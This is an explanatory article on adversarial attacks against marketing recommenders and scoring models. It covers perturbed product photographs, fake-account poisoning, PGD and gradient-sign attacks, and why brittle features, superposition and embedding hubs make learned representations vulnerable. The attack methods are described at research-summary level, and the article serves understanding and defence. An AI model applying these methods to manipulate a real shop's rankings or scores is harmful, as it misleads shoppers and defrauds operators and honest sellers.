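# Adversarial inputs to recommendation and scoring models in marketing, and why learned representations are vulnerable to them

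## What is an adversarial input to a marketing model, and who can supply one?

Online shops and advertisers use machine-learning models to make many small decisions. A recommender chooses and orders items for a user, such as the products a shopper sees on a home page or after a search. A scoring model gives each record a single number, such as the probability that a visitor will click, a prospect will buy or an order is fraudulent. Both rely largely on data from outsiders. Sellers upload product photographs and write titles, customers fill in forms, and anyone with a browser (or a program that imitates one) can generate clicks.

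An adversarial input is one that somebody crafts to make a trained model give the output they want, even though the thing it describes has not changed to justify that output. For example, a seller might replace a kettle's photograph with one that looks the same to shoppers but moves the kettle up forty places in the search results. The study of such inputs, called adversarial machine learning, developed mostly around image classifiers, after researchers found that barely visible changes to a picture could make a good classifier mislabel it with high confidence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, reports more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

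### One product, from photograph to search page

*Beyond Text* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes product search at the American retailer Target, where a yellow paper gift bag enters the system as a title and a photograph. An encoder, the part of a model that turns raw input into numbers, converts each of them into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an item, a user, a text or an image. Training places the embeddings of related things close together. At Target, a small network then blends the two embeddings, giving the title an average weight of 0.65 and the photograph the rest, and a further step mixes them. The bag ends up as 512 numbers in an index of about 8 million products.

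A shopper now types "small gift bag yellow". A text encoder turns the query into an embedding of its own, and the system retrieves the products that lie nearest to it. There are two common ways to measure nearness. For a query embedding q and an item embedding x, each with d numbers, the dot product multiplies them position by position and adds up the results:

s(q, x) = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + q_d x_d = ‖q‖ ‖x‖ cos(q, x)

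Here ‖x‖ is the length of the embedding, seen as an arrow from the origin, and cos(q, x) is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths, so it can reverse the ranking given by the dot product. For example, with two numbers instead of 512, let the query be (0.6, 0.8), one item (0.8, 0.6) and another (3, 0). The first item points in nearly the same direction as the query, so it ranks higher on cosine similarity, with 0.96 against 0.6. But the second is three times as long, which puts it ahead on the dot product, with 1.8 against 0.96. Google's *Candidate generation overview* explains that items that appear often in the training data tend to have long embeddings, so a dot-product score tends to favour popular items.

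Target uses cosine similarity and has no later stage that reorders the results, so the position of the bag's embedding determines its place on the page. Most large shops use more stages. *OneMall* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese video and shopping platform Kuaishou, describes the usual arrangement. A retrieval model picks perhaps 1,000 items from the whole pool based on a user's latest 100 interactions. A slower ranking model, which can use many more features, then estimates how likely the user is to click or buy each one. The system combines these estimates into one score per item, sorts by it and displays the top of the list.

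Product content can matter at this later stage too. *MMRM* (2026) reports that the Chinese retailer JD added embeddings built from product content to its search ranking, which raised the click-through rate by 0.42% in a week-long test on live traffic, and then deployed the new model in full. *Pailitao-VL* (2026) describes a re-ranking model on the Pailitao shopping platform that raised the value of goods sold by 6% in standardised product categories. Gains like these explain why shops keep giving photographs and text more weight in the ranking, which also gives more influence to whoever supplies them.

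The usual measure of an attack on a recommender is the hit rate at K, the share of users whose top K recommendations include the target item. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets K at 20 and counts only real users, excluding accounts the attacker runs, so a hit rate of 1% means that one real user in a hundred would find the item in their top 20. The hit rate alone overstates the effect of an attack on an item that was already recommended often. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by subtracting the item's hit rate under the unattacked model.

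### One customer record, from form to score

Scoring models are less visible, because the people they score seldom see the result. Suppose a visitor to a software company's site asks for a brochure and enters a name, job title and employer. In Dynamics 365 Sales, Microsoft's program for sales teams, this becomes a lead, the record of a possible customer. The scoring model starts from a set of standard attributes (Microsoft, *Configure predictive lead scoring*). An administrator can add others from the lead and from the contact and account linked to it (Microsoft, *Edit and retrain a lead scoring model*). The salesperson sees the score in a column of the lead list.

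The score comes with a grade, which Microsoft's *Lead management FAQs* describes as "just grouping scores in four buckets" that the administrator can configure. This grouping affects what an attack has to achieve. If the sales team only calls leads in the top bucket, a record just below the boundary needs only a very small increase in score to be treated differently, while the same increase makes no difference to a record in the middle of a bucket. Fraud checks that block an order above some threshold have the same property.

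### Channels, goals and knowledge

Sellers have the most scope to supply adversarial inputs because they have almost complete control over the photographs, titles and descriptions in their own listings. This control matters more as large language models are added to recommender systems. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which the language model itself produces the recommendations from systems in which it only encodes item text for a conventional recommender. The seller's wording affects the recommendations in both, and the survey describes recommenders that rely on text as especially vulnerable to small malicious edits of item descriptions.

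Customers control what they type into forms, and a recommender infers their taste from their history of clicks, baskets and purchases. Bots can generate the same kinds of data in bulk, to the extent that registration limits and bot detection allow. Anyone can publish a web page, which can carry adversarial input to a shopping agent (an AI system that compares, recommends or buys products for a user) if the agent reads the page before choosing.

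A seller wants to promote an item or demote a rival's. Somebody with a stolen card wants a low fraud score for a fraudulent order. With lead scores, the attacker may instead want a high score, since an agency paid per qualified lead gains from worthless records that score well. Vassilev and colleagues classify all of these as integrity violations, in which the attacker makes a system produce outputs that serve the attacker's purpose instead of the system's. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds untargeted attacks, which make all recommendations worse. A seller has little use for those. Demotion is harder than promotion because an attacker can't edit a competitor's listing, and so has to work through clicks, reviews and fake accounts, or push enough other items above it.

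Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. Hardly any seller knows this much, and researchers study the case mainly to find out how much damage an attack could do. In a black-box attack, the model's internals are hidden, but the attacker may still be able to send queries and see the results. Any seller on a marketplace can do this by running a search and checking where their item ranks. The weakest attackers can't see any results. Someone who submits a form, for example, usually never learns the score, so they have to prepare the input without feedback or test it on a surrogate model, a model of their own that stands in for the hidden one.

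An attacker may have partial knowledge of a model, and the literature labels such cases inconsistently, so readers need to check what a "black-box" attacker actually had. Mao and colleagues call their attack black-box, although their attacker holds part of the platform's training data, or data from a closely related source. Under the NIST definitions, access to data that resemble the training set makes an attack gray-box. Their assumption is still reasonable, since Amazon and the games shop Steam have published parts of their data. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) similarly argues that anyone can collect images, titles and descriptions by browsing Amazon, whereas the architecture and parameters of a live recommender are hard to learn, partly because operators combine several models and update them often.

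### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes what a trained model reads when it is in use. The kettle's photograph is an example: the model stays exactly as it was, and only the picture is different. Researchers write the task as a search for a small change δ to an input x:

minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In this formula, f is the trained model, y* is the output the attacker wants, and ℓ measures how far the actual output is from it. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to each part of the input (for images, usually each colour channel of each pixel). Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method, searches for δ in small steps while staying within the budget.

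A poisoning attack changes the data from which a model learns. In an attack by Mao and colleagues, the attacker wants to promote a target item to chosen users who have no particular interest in it. The attacker uses a surrogate model to find a second item that is easier to recommend to those users, then opens accounts whose histories contain both items. A recommender trained on these histories learns to associate the two, so the target rises in the rankings along with the second item. In a dataset of Amazon book purchases, with fake accounts amounting to 0.1% of the user base, the target reached a hit rate at 20 of 1.14% against one common type of recommender, while the closest comparable attack got zero. With fake accounts at 0.05%, the hit rate fell to 0.38%.

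The experiments used public datasets, one of which has only about 6,000 users, so 0.05% of its users is three accounts. On a platform with a million users, it would be 500. The experiments also did not include a platform's full defences against fake accounts, so the results are better evidence about the learning algorithm than about any shop.

Poisoning has the longer history in this field. Researchers have studied fake-profile or "shilling" attacks, in which invented users rate an item up or down, since the early 2000s. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020), in *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, give one reason why methods from image research did not carry over directly. Classic recommenders work from user IDs, item IDs and ratings, and even a small change to a user ID produces a different user. The pixels in a product photograph can be changed slightly, so a recommender that uses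 photographs is open to a kind of attack that does not work on one built only on purchase records.

An evasion attack changes a model's output even if the operator has frozen the model, whereas a poisoning attack changes it only after the next round of training. Live systems rarely stay frozen. Dynamics 365 can retrain its lead model automatically every 15 days. At Kuaishou, each showing of an item to a user becomes a training example, together with what the user did next. Target trained its search model on three months of logs, using a label that gives click rate a weight of one, add-to-cart rate a weight of five and purchase rate a weight of ten.

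In such a system, the altered photograph raises the kettle's ranking, so more shoppers see it, and some buy it because it is a decent kettle. The logs record these genuine purchases, and at the next retraining the model learns to predict more sales for the kettle. The evasion has then become a kind of poisoning, even though the seller used no fake accounts. The seller could put the old photograph back and perhaps keep some of the gain.

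The loop can also lower an item's rank, because an item that doesn't belong near the top will be shown without being clicked, and the next model may push it back down. Whether the item rises or falls probably depends on how good the product is and how well the operator corrects for the clicks that any item gets just for being high on the page, a bias that Google's *Scoring* tells designers to remove.

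A false click history can also act as both evasion and poisoning. It changes the recommendations for its own account as soon as the model reads it, which Zhao and colleagues class as evasion. It affects other shoppers' recommendations only after it enters the training data, which is the route *AlignPoison* studies.

### Where honest optimisation ends

Sellers also change their listings for good reasons, and many of these changes raise their rank. The definition of an adversarial input separates the clear cases. If the old photograph of the gift bag was so dark that the yellow looked brown, a new one taken in daylight gives the model and the shopper the same true information, and the search engine should rank the listing higher for "small gift bag yellow". A pattern of pixel changes that no shopper can see is adversarial if it raises the listing's rank, because it gives the shopper no information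 about the bag.

A wrong ranking is not evidence of manipulation, however. When Zhang and colleagues at Target searched for "instant pot" with a version of their model that used only titles, it ranked cookbooks for the appliance above the appliance itself. The cookbooks' titles were accurate, and their publishers had not tried to manipulate the ranking.

The disputed cases lie in between, and the most familiar is the keyword-laden title. A title that strings together "gift bag yellow party birthday wedding baby shower" may be accurate, and sellers can argue that shoppers search with those words and that rivals use them too. Each seller has sound reasons for writing such titles, but the practice makes search worse for everyone. The Target team write that sellers increasingly word titles to match more searches rather than to describe the product naturally, and that this keeps widening the gap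 between the title and what a shopper sees.

A good test is whether the seller's change tells a buyer something true and relevant that the listing did not already make plain. This test works well for the extreme cases but does not settle the case of the long title, because people disagree over whether "wedding" is relevant to a paper bag. It is still better than asking whether the seller would have made the change if no model read the listing. That question would rule out the pixel pattern, but it would also rule out filling in a material or size field that only the search engine uses, which is helpful and honest.

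NIST defines an integrity violation in terms of a system failing "its intended objectives", but a shop's objectives can conflict. Target trains its model with a weight of 0.7 on engagement (clicks, baskets and purchases) and 0.3 on relevance to the query. When the team dropped relevance altogether in a test of the title-only model, the quality of the top result, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.802 to 0.814 judged by engagement and fell from 0.890 to 0.866 judged by relevance. A lurid photograph that draws clicks to a product that poorly matches the query would count as a success by engagement and a failure by relevance. Whether the seller has manipulated the system or served it well depends partly on the objectives the shop set for the model, which sellers have to guess.

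## Why can a small change to an input move a learned representation so far?

An altered photograph of a kettle can look the same to shoppers, because no pixel has changed by much, and still receive a very different score. A model combines a very large number of pixel values, so an attacker who knows which way to change each one can make all the small changes push the score in the same direction. Researchers disagree about why training produces models that are so sensitive to these combined changes. The main explanations are that the models behave too much like linear functions, that they rely on patterns that predict well but are easily disrupted, and that they represent more features than they have dimensions.

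### Small changes that add up

Take the simplest kind of scoring model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A common input size for image encoders is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let each input run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), and suppose that every weight is either +0.0001 or −0.0001. A change δ to the photograph then changes the score by

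w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_nδ_n

With a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can change each input by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. To increase the score most, the attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, each by the full amount. Each input then adds only about three millionths to the score, but together they add 0.47. If scores usually lie between 0 and 1, that could move a product from the middle of the list to the top.

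Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Here it is typically √150,528 × 0.0001 × 0.031, or about 0.0012. The aligned change has an effect 388 times as large, although every pixel moves by the same amount in both cases. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail against an attacker.

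Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument when other researchers were blaming the complexity of deep networks. If each of n inputs changes by at most ε and the weights have average size m, a perturbation aligned with the weights can change the weighted sum by εmn, which grows with n. They tested a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε set to 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. That is a large perturbation, but people can still read the digits, and the model is too simple for complexity to explain the errors.

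Doubling a photograph's width and height gives the model four times as many inputs, but that doesn't necessarily make the photograph easier to attack. The weights would probably shrink in training, since the scores of ordinary photographs would otherwise grow too. The formula does suggest that marketing inputs with few values are less exposed. A lead form with ten fields gives an attacker only ten values to change, and ten tiny changes can't add up to much unless the model is very sensitive to one of them.

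An image encoder has many layers of weighted sums, with nonlinear steps between them such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are still close to linear, because designers choose components that behave linearly to make training easier. An attacker can then use the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient lists how fast the model's error changes as each input changes.

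The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves each input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step the image format could record, changed the label that a large classifier gave to a photograph. On a deeper network for handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 produced wrong answers for 89.4% of the images. Training such networks on images with random noise hardly helped, with error rates under attack of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. This is consistent with the linear example, where random changes tend to cancel out.

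The strict version of the linear explanation is wrong, however. A network built from ReLUs is exactly linear within small regions of its input space, but its response changes slope at the borders between them. If the strict version held, a photograph and its adversarial counterpart would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a path in the fast-gradient direction crosses more borders than a path in a random direction. The effects of small changes can still add up without exact linearity. The response only has to keep rising, on the whole, along the attacker's path, and the attacker can correct the direction after each small move.

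### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a way of making those corrections. With f, ℓ and y* as in the formula for an evasion attack, each step is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − α · sign(∇ℓ(f(x_t), y*)) )

Here x_t is the altered photograph after t steps, ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the photograph, and α is the size of one step. Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the formula with a plus sign because their attacker wants to increase the error on the correct label rather than reach a chosen output.

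The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and runs the model on it. The attacker then computes the gradient using the same software that trains networks, which works backwards through the layers from the output to the pixels. Using only the sign of each number in the gradient, the attacker moves each pixel value up or down by α, applies the projection and repeats from the new point. In an attack on product search, f could be the image encoder, and ℓ could be the distance between the photograph's embedding and that of the query "small gift bag yellow".

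Suppose the red channel of one pixel starts at 100 on a 0–255 scale, and the attack can change it by at most 8, in steps of 2. If the gradient keeps its sign, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection then keeps it there. If the sign flips because the other pixels have changed, the value comes back down. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the value to 108 in one step and left it there.

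A method that follows the slope can get stuck at a point that is better than everything nearby but much worse than points further away. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The error levelled off after a few steps, and its final values were close together, with no extreme outliers. But the perturbations pointed in very different directions, with angles between them close to 90°. An image therefore has many adversarial versions that work about equally well, and a filter that recognised one could easily miss the rest.

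PGD needs the model's gradients, so a seller could not run it directly on a shop's hidden encoder. They would have to run it on a surrogate model and hope the result transfers.

### Predictive but brittle features

Linearity accounts for how small changes accumulate, but it leaves open what the sensitive directions stand for. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, many of them correspond to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when it correlates with the label on average:

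E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates after an attacker has made the most damaging change that the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · g(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. An invented example shows why a model would rely on such a feature. The model has to predict whether a product will sell from two measurements of its photograph. The first is the size of the product in the frame, which averages +1 for products that sell and −1 for those that don't, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is a faint texture from the cameras of a studio that successful brands like to use. It averages only +0.02 for products that sell and −0.02 for those that don't, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so it is very consistent.

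If both measurements follow normal distributions and are independent, texture alone gives the right answer for 98% of photographs and size alone for 84%. The most accurate model uses both, with a weight of 1 on size and 200 on texture, and is right 98.7% of the time. If attackers can change each measurement by up to 0.04, they can give any poor seller the texture of a good one, or a good seller the texture of a poor one, and the model's accuracy falls to about 9%. A model that used only size would lose about one percentage point. Ordinary training still produces the model that uses both, because its objective counts correct predictions and doesn't account for attackers.

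Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for such patterns in real photographs. They slightly perturbed each training image so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a new class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might therefore carry the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on the relabelled images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

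In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs were relabeled as cats, for example. The fixed rule makes the test much harder because the visible content of the training images consistently points to the wrong answer. A classifier that learned from what people can see would call every dog in the test a cat. The table gives the trained classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger images.

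| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The classifier could have learned the right classes only from the perturbations in the relabelled images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs and help to classify them. Some of the accuracy could instead come from perturbations slightly strengthening the visible features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate by Gabriel Goh that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy in the random version. Leakage does not explain the 43.7% result well, because the visible features in that experiment would lead the classifier to the wrong classes.

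"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also reports a reverse experiment, which rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust classifier used. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier. Since removing the other features from the data made the model harder to fool, at least part of the weakness comes from the data.

Some adversarial inputs don't fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention perturbations, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of trained weights. Brittle and robust features are also not always clearly distinct. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some brittle features respond to small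 patterns that look meaningless by themselves but are closely connected to patterns people would recognise.

An encoder trained on clicks and purchases probably also picks up brittle features, since training labels such as Target's record what shoppers did but not why. The experiments on animal photographs can't show whether any shop's data contains something like the studio texture.

### Five features in two dimensions

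The last main explanation concerns how a network stores features. An embedding of 512 numbers has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. The properties that might matter for a product, from its colour and material to the occasions it suits, could easily number more than 512. A network can fit more features in by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, adds the condition that some decoder must still be able to recover each feature to within a stated error.

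Write the embedding as a sum of feature directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1 and each multiplied by the strength a of that feature in the input. To read feature j, a network takes the dot product of the embedding h with the direction v_j:

v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i), summed over all the other features i

The sum on the right is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features. It is zero if the directions are at right angles.

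A simple example has five features in two dimensions, with their directions spaced 72° apart around a circle. Neighbouring features have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and features that aren't neighbours have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.81. If a single feature is active at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. A network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. The active feature's reading is then 0.69 and the others are zero, so two dimensions are enough to identify which of the five features is active.

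Now suppose both neighbours of one feature are active at strength 1 and that feature is at zero. The absent feature reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The two present features partly cancel each other, so each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. After the same clean-up, the absent feature reads 0.31 and the other four read zero, so the network's output shows the absent feature and neither of the two that are present.

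This scheme works in normal use because features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, a given pair appears together in one input in 10,000, but an attacker can produce that combination on purpose.

In a large embedding, an attacker doesn't have to activate any feature strongly, because many tiny activations add up in the target feature's reading, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. If 1,000 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.02 adds 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 to the target's reading, as much as if the target were fully present. Small changes accumulate the same way in the linear scorer, with pixels in place of features. This would also explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise, since the 1,000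 features don't need to have anything in common except their overlap with the target.

### Controlling the overlap

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by building a network whose overlaps could be set in advance and giving it an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, divided into one block per class. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. The network compresses the input to m numbers, then computes a score for each of k classes. Because m is smaller than k, the classes must share dimensions, but the network still answers correctly more than 95% of the time. Since the correct answer depends only on the block totals, they could recompute it after every attack. They counted an attack as a success only if the network's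 answer changed while the correct answer stayed the same.

For such a network, the best attack follows from a short calculation. Let W be the matrix that turns the input into the bottleneck representation, and let w_source and w_target be the directions along which the network reads the two classes. A perturbation δ changes the target's lead over the source by (w_target − w_source)·Wδ. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that raises this most is

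δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_target − w_source)

In this network, each input has nearly the same direction in the bottleneck as its class. The attack therefore changes each input in proportion to how much its class overlaps with the path from source to target. Inputs that belong to neither the source nor the target class also change, so the pattern looks arbitrary to anyone who can't see the bottleneck.

The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for thirty classes in ten and 0.92 for ninety in thirty. Random directions had a similarity of zero. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula holds for any network of this linear form, whether or not its features overlap, and PGD is designed to find such directions. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone does not show that superposition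 causes the weakness.

In control experiments where the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any of the budgets tried. When the researchers kept the bottleneck at a fixed width and added classes, the network became steadily easier to attack. When they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. Overlap between directions clearly creates the weakness in this task. The complete failure of the attacks depends on the task, though, because without overlap, any change large enough to alter the network's answer also alters the correct one, which is not guaranteed for photographs.

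Stevinson and colleagues then moved to photographs, using vision transformers (networks that process an image as a grid of small patches) with a bottleneck inserted before the final layer. For each successful attack, they compared how much the perturbation pushed towards each class with the push expected from the overlaps in the final layer. They left out the source and target classes because including them would have inflated the match. In one attack that made the network classify a truck as a car, the perturbation also pushed away from "horse" and towards "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

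On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the two profiles fell from 0.89 with a bottleneck of two dimensions to 0.16 with ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The decline fits the theory, but part of it probably comes from the measure itself. When ten classes share two dimensions, almost any move towards one class must also affect several others. With ten dimensions, the classes barely overlap and the prediction for the other classes is close to zero, leaving little to correlate.

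The narrow networks also classify poorly. The one with a two-dimensional bottleneck got 58.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten dimensions. But a different type of network, whose accuracy was more stable, showed the same decline in overlap as the bottleneck widened, so the narrow networks' lower accuracy does not explain that decline.

Shi and colleagues report that the accuracy of these classifiers under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the bottleneck widened, which is a harder problem for the theory. If overlap in the final layer were the main cause of their vulnerability, giving every class its own dimension should have helped a good deal. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, which widening the final bottleneck does not change, but nobody has measured whether that accounts for the remaining weakness.

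Networks without an inserted bottleneck can also end up using few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10 and varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a weak penalty, 29 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the embeddings, and the correlation was 0.14. With the strongest penalty, six were enough, and the correlation rose to 0.79. Weight decay is part of ordinary training, so an operator could compress a representation without meaning to. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They suggest that it may be the main cause where capacity is tight and matter less elsewhere.

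### Evidence from adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. The first of their four lines of evidence is a theoretical argument that superposition could explain all the adversarial phenomena they know of, including the relabelled-data experiment. They think the new classifier learned from the perturbations because these activated overlapping combinations of features that are useful in their own right.

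The second comes from a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features are sparser, the network represents more of them in the same space. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions with different levels of sparsity and attacked each with perturbations limited to 10% of the average length of an input. Networks that represented more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, with a correlation of about 0.99 in one form of the test. However, vulnerability dipped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs, probably because an active feature then makes its partner's reading negative, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the feature directions are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

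For the third line of evidence, they tested cause and effect in the reverse direction. Adversarial training, a defence in which the model learns from attacked inputs as well as clean ones, reduced the number of features per dimension in the toy networks.

The fourth extends this to ResNet18, an image classifier, and is much less direct. Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition itself. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a classifier's activations from a small number of active components. The autoencoders made smaller errors on classifiers with more adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but Shi and colleagues object that nobody has tested the alternatives. Shi and colleagues also cite Bereska and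 colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features differently and found that it can increase as a model becomes more robust.

Images attacked with PGD activated an average of 351 autoencoder components in the last stage of ResNet18, compared with 126 for clean images. We would expect this increase if the attack works by switching on many overlapping features. Images attacked with the one-step method activated only 128.

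In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the brittle-feature account with superposition. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for brittle features. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested, while with ordinary training it kept all 100 at two of those levels. On this view, adversarial training makes a network discard its brittle features, which leaves more room for the rest.

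The link is plausible, but Elimadi's experiment comes close to assuming it. The settings he gives imply an attack budget of roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore create or erase any weak feature, and the network gains little by keeping it. He also tested only levels of sparsity at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features than ordinary training.

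The two accounts disagree about what makes a feature brittle. For Ilyas and colleagues, brittleness depends on the data and the attacker's budget. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the output. A wider embedding might help if the overlap is at fault, but it would not remove brittle patterns in the data. Robustness stayed low and flat in the wider classifiers, which favours Ilyas and colleagues' account, or at least shows that widening one layer is not enough. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether superposition is necessary for the weakness in general deep networks, and how often it is the cause.

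### Overlap in recommender embeddings

None of these attack experiments used a recommender. The closest work is by a team at Amazon, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*. They treat each user as a mixture of a few behavioural modes, such as "dog lover" or "new parent". If a system represents a user by the average of the embeddings of the products they bought, that average is approximately

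u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_Kd_K

where d_k is the average embedding of purchases typical of mode k and w_k is that mode's share of the user's behaviour. Most of the shares are zero. This is the same kind of sum as in the pentagon example, with modes in place of features.

Kozaczuk and colleagues tested the idea on 100,000 invented shoppers. Each shopper had two to six of 75 modes and a matching purchase history written by a language model. Sparse autoencoders recovered most of the modes from the embeddings alone. On two public datasets, using the recovered modes to find groups of users from plain-language descriptions worked at least as well as the older methods tested for comparison. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to matrix factorisation, a classic technique that learns an embedding for each user and item from past interactions. Both papers are about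 making embeddings interpretable rather than attacking them.

Some of Stevinson and colleagues' results on classifiers should carry over to recommenders that rank by dot product, because these recommenders compute scores in the same way as the classifiers' final layer, with products in place of classes. At Target, about 8 million product embeddings share 512 dimensions, so at most 512 of them can all be at right angles to one another.

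But much of this overlap is deliberate. Any overlap between two classes was a fault in the artificial task, but in a shop "coffee connoisseur" and "home barista" ought to overlap, because people who buy beans often want a grinder. A recommender whose products all had independent directions could learn nothing about one product from the sales of another. The control that stopped every attack in the artificial task therefore has no useful equivalent in product search. Only the overlap between unrelated properties could be removed without making the recommendations worse, and it is hard to distinguish from useful overlap using the embeddings alone.

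No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether superposition makes recommender embeddings easier to attack. A researcher could train the same recommender with embeddings of several widths, attack each version with the same budget and check whether attacks succeed more often when unrelated modes overlap more. Until then, the superposition account of marketing models is an inference from toy networks and image classifiers. The accumulation argument requires less extrapolation when the model takes photographs as input, because the image encoders that shops use process large numbers of pixels, as the laboratory classifiers do.

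## What does ranking by distance between embeddings add to the weakness?

A search engine compares each product's embedding with shoppers' queries, so moving one embedding close to many queries can change the results of thousands of searches, whereas an altered photograph that fools a classifier causes an error only for that photograph. Some embeddings end up close to many queries by accident.

### Natural hubs

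Target's search uses nearest-neighbour retrieval, which finds the K items whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. "Similar products" lists work the same way, with a product in place of the query. When embeddings have many dimensions, a few items, called hubs, appear in a great many lists, while other items appear in none.

Suppose five products are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a sixth is at the centre, and K is 1. Each outer product is 1 away from the central product and 1.18 away from the closest product on the circle, so its nearest neighbour is the central product. The central product therefore appears in five lists. Its own list holds one of the outer products, and the other four appear in no list. The counts always add up to K times the number of lists, so a hub's extra appearances leave fewer for the other items.

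In two dimensions, at most five products can have the same central product as their nearest neighbour, because a sixth would be at least as close to another outer product as to the centre. In 512 dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to one another, so products at distance 1 from the centre in random directions are about 1.41 from each other. Thousands of them can therefore share the centre as their nearest neighbour.

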